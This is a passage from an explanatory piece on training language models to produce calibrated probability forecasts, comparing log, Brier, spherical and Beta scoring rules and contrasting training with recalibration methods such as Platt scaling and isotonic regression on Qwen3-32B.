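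Suppose a long shot has a true chance of 5% and the model's eight forecasts are all close to that. If the event doesn't happen, the lower forecasts score slightly better, and if it does, the higher ones score much better. That large but rare reward keeps the forecasts from sinking to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the eight scores makes the small and large rewards about equal, so training pushes the forecasts down 95% of the time and up by a similar amount only 5% of the time. The model would learn to answer 0%, as it would under absolute loss.

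The results below cover 965 held-out questions with five answers each. The last three columns, from the bias–information–noise model, show how much each component reduced the estimated Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's score.

| Training score | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |
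| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

All five trained versions beat the untrained model, and the 95% intervals for the improvement in Brier score exclude zero. Most of the gain came from reducing bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often, which suited a test set where only 28.5% of the events happened. The training set had a similar base rate, 27%, so part of what the models learned may be how often questions of this kind resolve "yes". If so, that would make their forecasts less accurate on a set where most events happen.

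Training on a score didn't reliably produce the best model on that score. The model trained on Beta(2,8) came third on it, behind the models trained on the log and Brier scores, and the model trained on Beta(8,8) came last of the five on Beta(8,8). A reward weighted towards low probabilities therefore won't necessarily improve them.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because Turtel and colleagues trained each version only once for the main comparison. When they repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the Brier version's advantage in AUC disappeared, and both versions averaged 0.7395. The Brier version's AUC ranged from 0.733 to 0.752 across seeds, a wider spread than the gap between the two versions in the table. The log version still had the lower calibration error, averaging 0.043 against 0.066.

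The bias–information–noise results held up better across the three seeds, with the Brier versions still having more information and the log versions less noise. This is compatible with equal AUCs because ranking quality in the bias–information–noise model depends on both information and noise, so more noise can offset more information. If the pattern is real, Brier training would suit people who average many runs, and log training would suit those who use a single run.

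The Beta(8,8) version also produced about seven times as much text per answer as the spherical version, so the two differed in computation as well as in the score they used.

The experiment's results don't show whether events that a trained model puts at 1% happen 1% of the time, which is the main question for long shots. The calibration error groups all probabilities below 10% in one bin. Because of the 0.1% floor, training also didn't reward the models for distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01%.

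### Training compared with recalibration

If training mostly corrects bias, a fitted formula might achieve much of the same gain. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) supports this. Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007, which suggests that training had already made most of the correction a formula could make.

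Dai and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-32B. Turtel's group had already trained a version of that model with the log score. Dai and colleagues also built a third option, a small language model that reads the question and the original forecast and produces a revised forecast. They trained it on outcomes and human forecasts. Because it reads the question, it can revise two 5% forecasts differently and so change how events are ranked.

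| Version of Qwen3-32B | Brier score | AUC | Brier score on Kalshi questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.158 | 0.661 | 0.238 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.143 | 0.700 | Not reported |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.662 | 0.244 |
| Trained with the log score | 0.137 | 0.677 | 0.258 |
| Corrected by a model that reads the question | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.228 |

Isotonic regression matched the trained model's Brier score with almost no compute. Training improved discrimination, but averaging ten runs of the original model improved it more. On the Kalshi questions, the trained model did worse than the original and slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. But a smaller trained forecaster, OpenForecaster-8B, did better on Kalshi than the model it started from (0.244 against 0.258).
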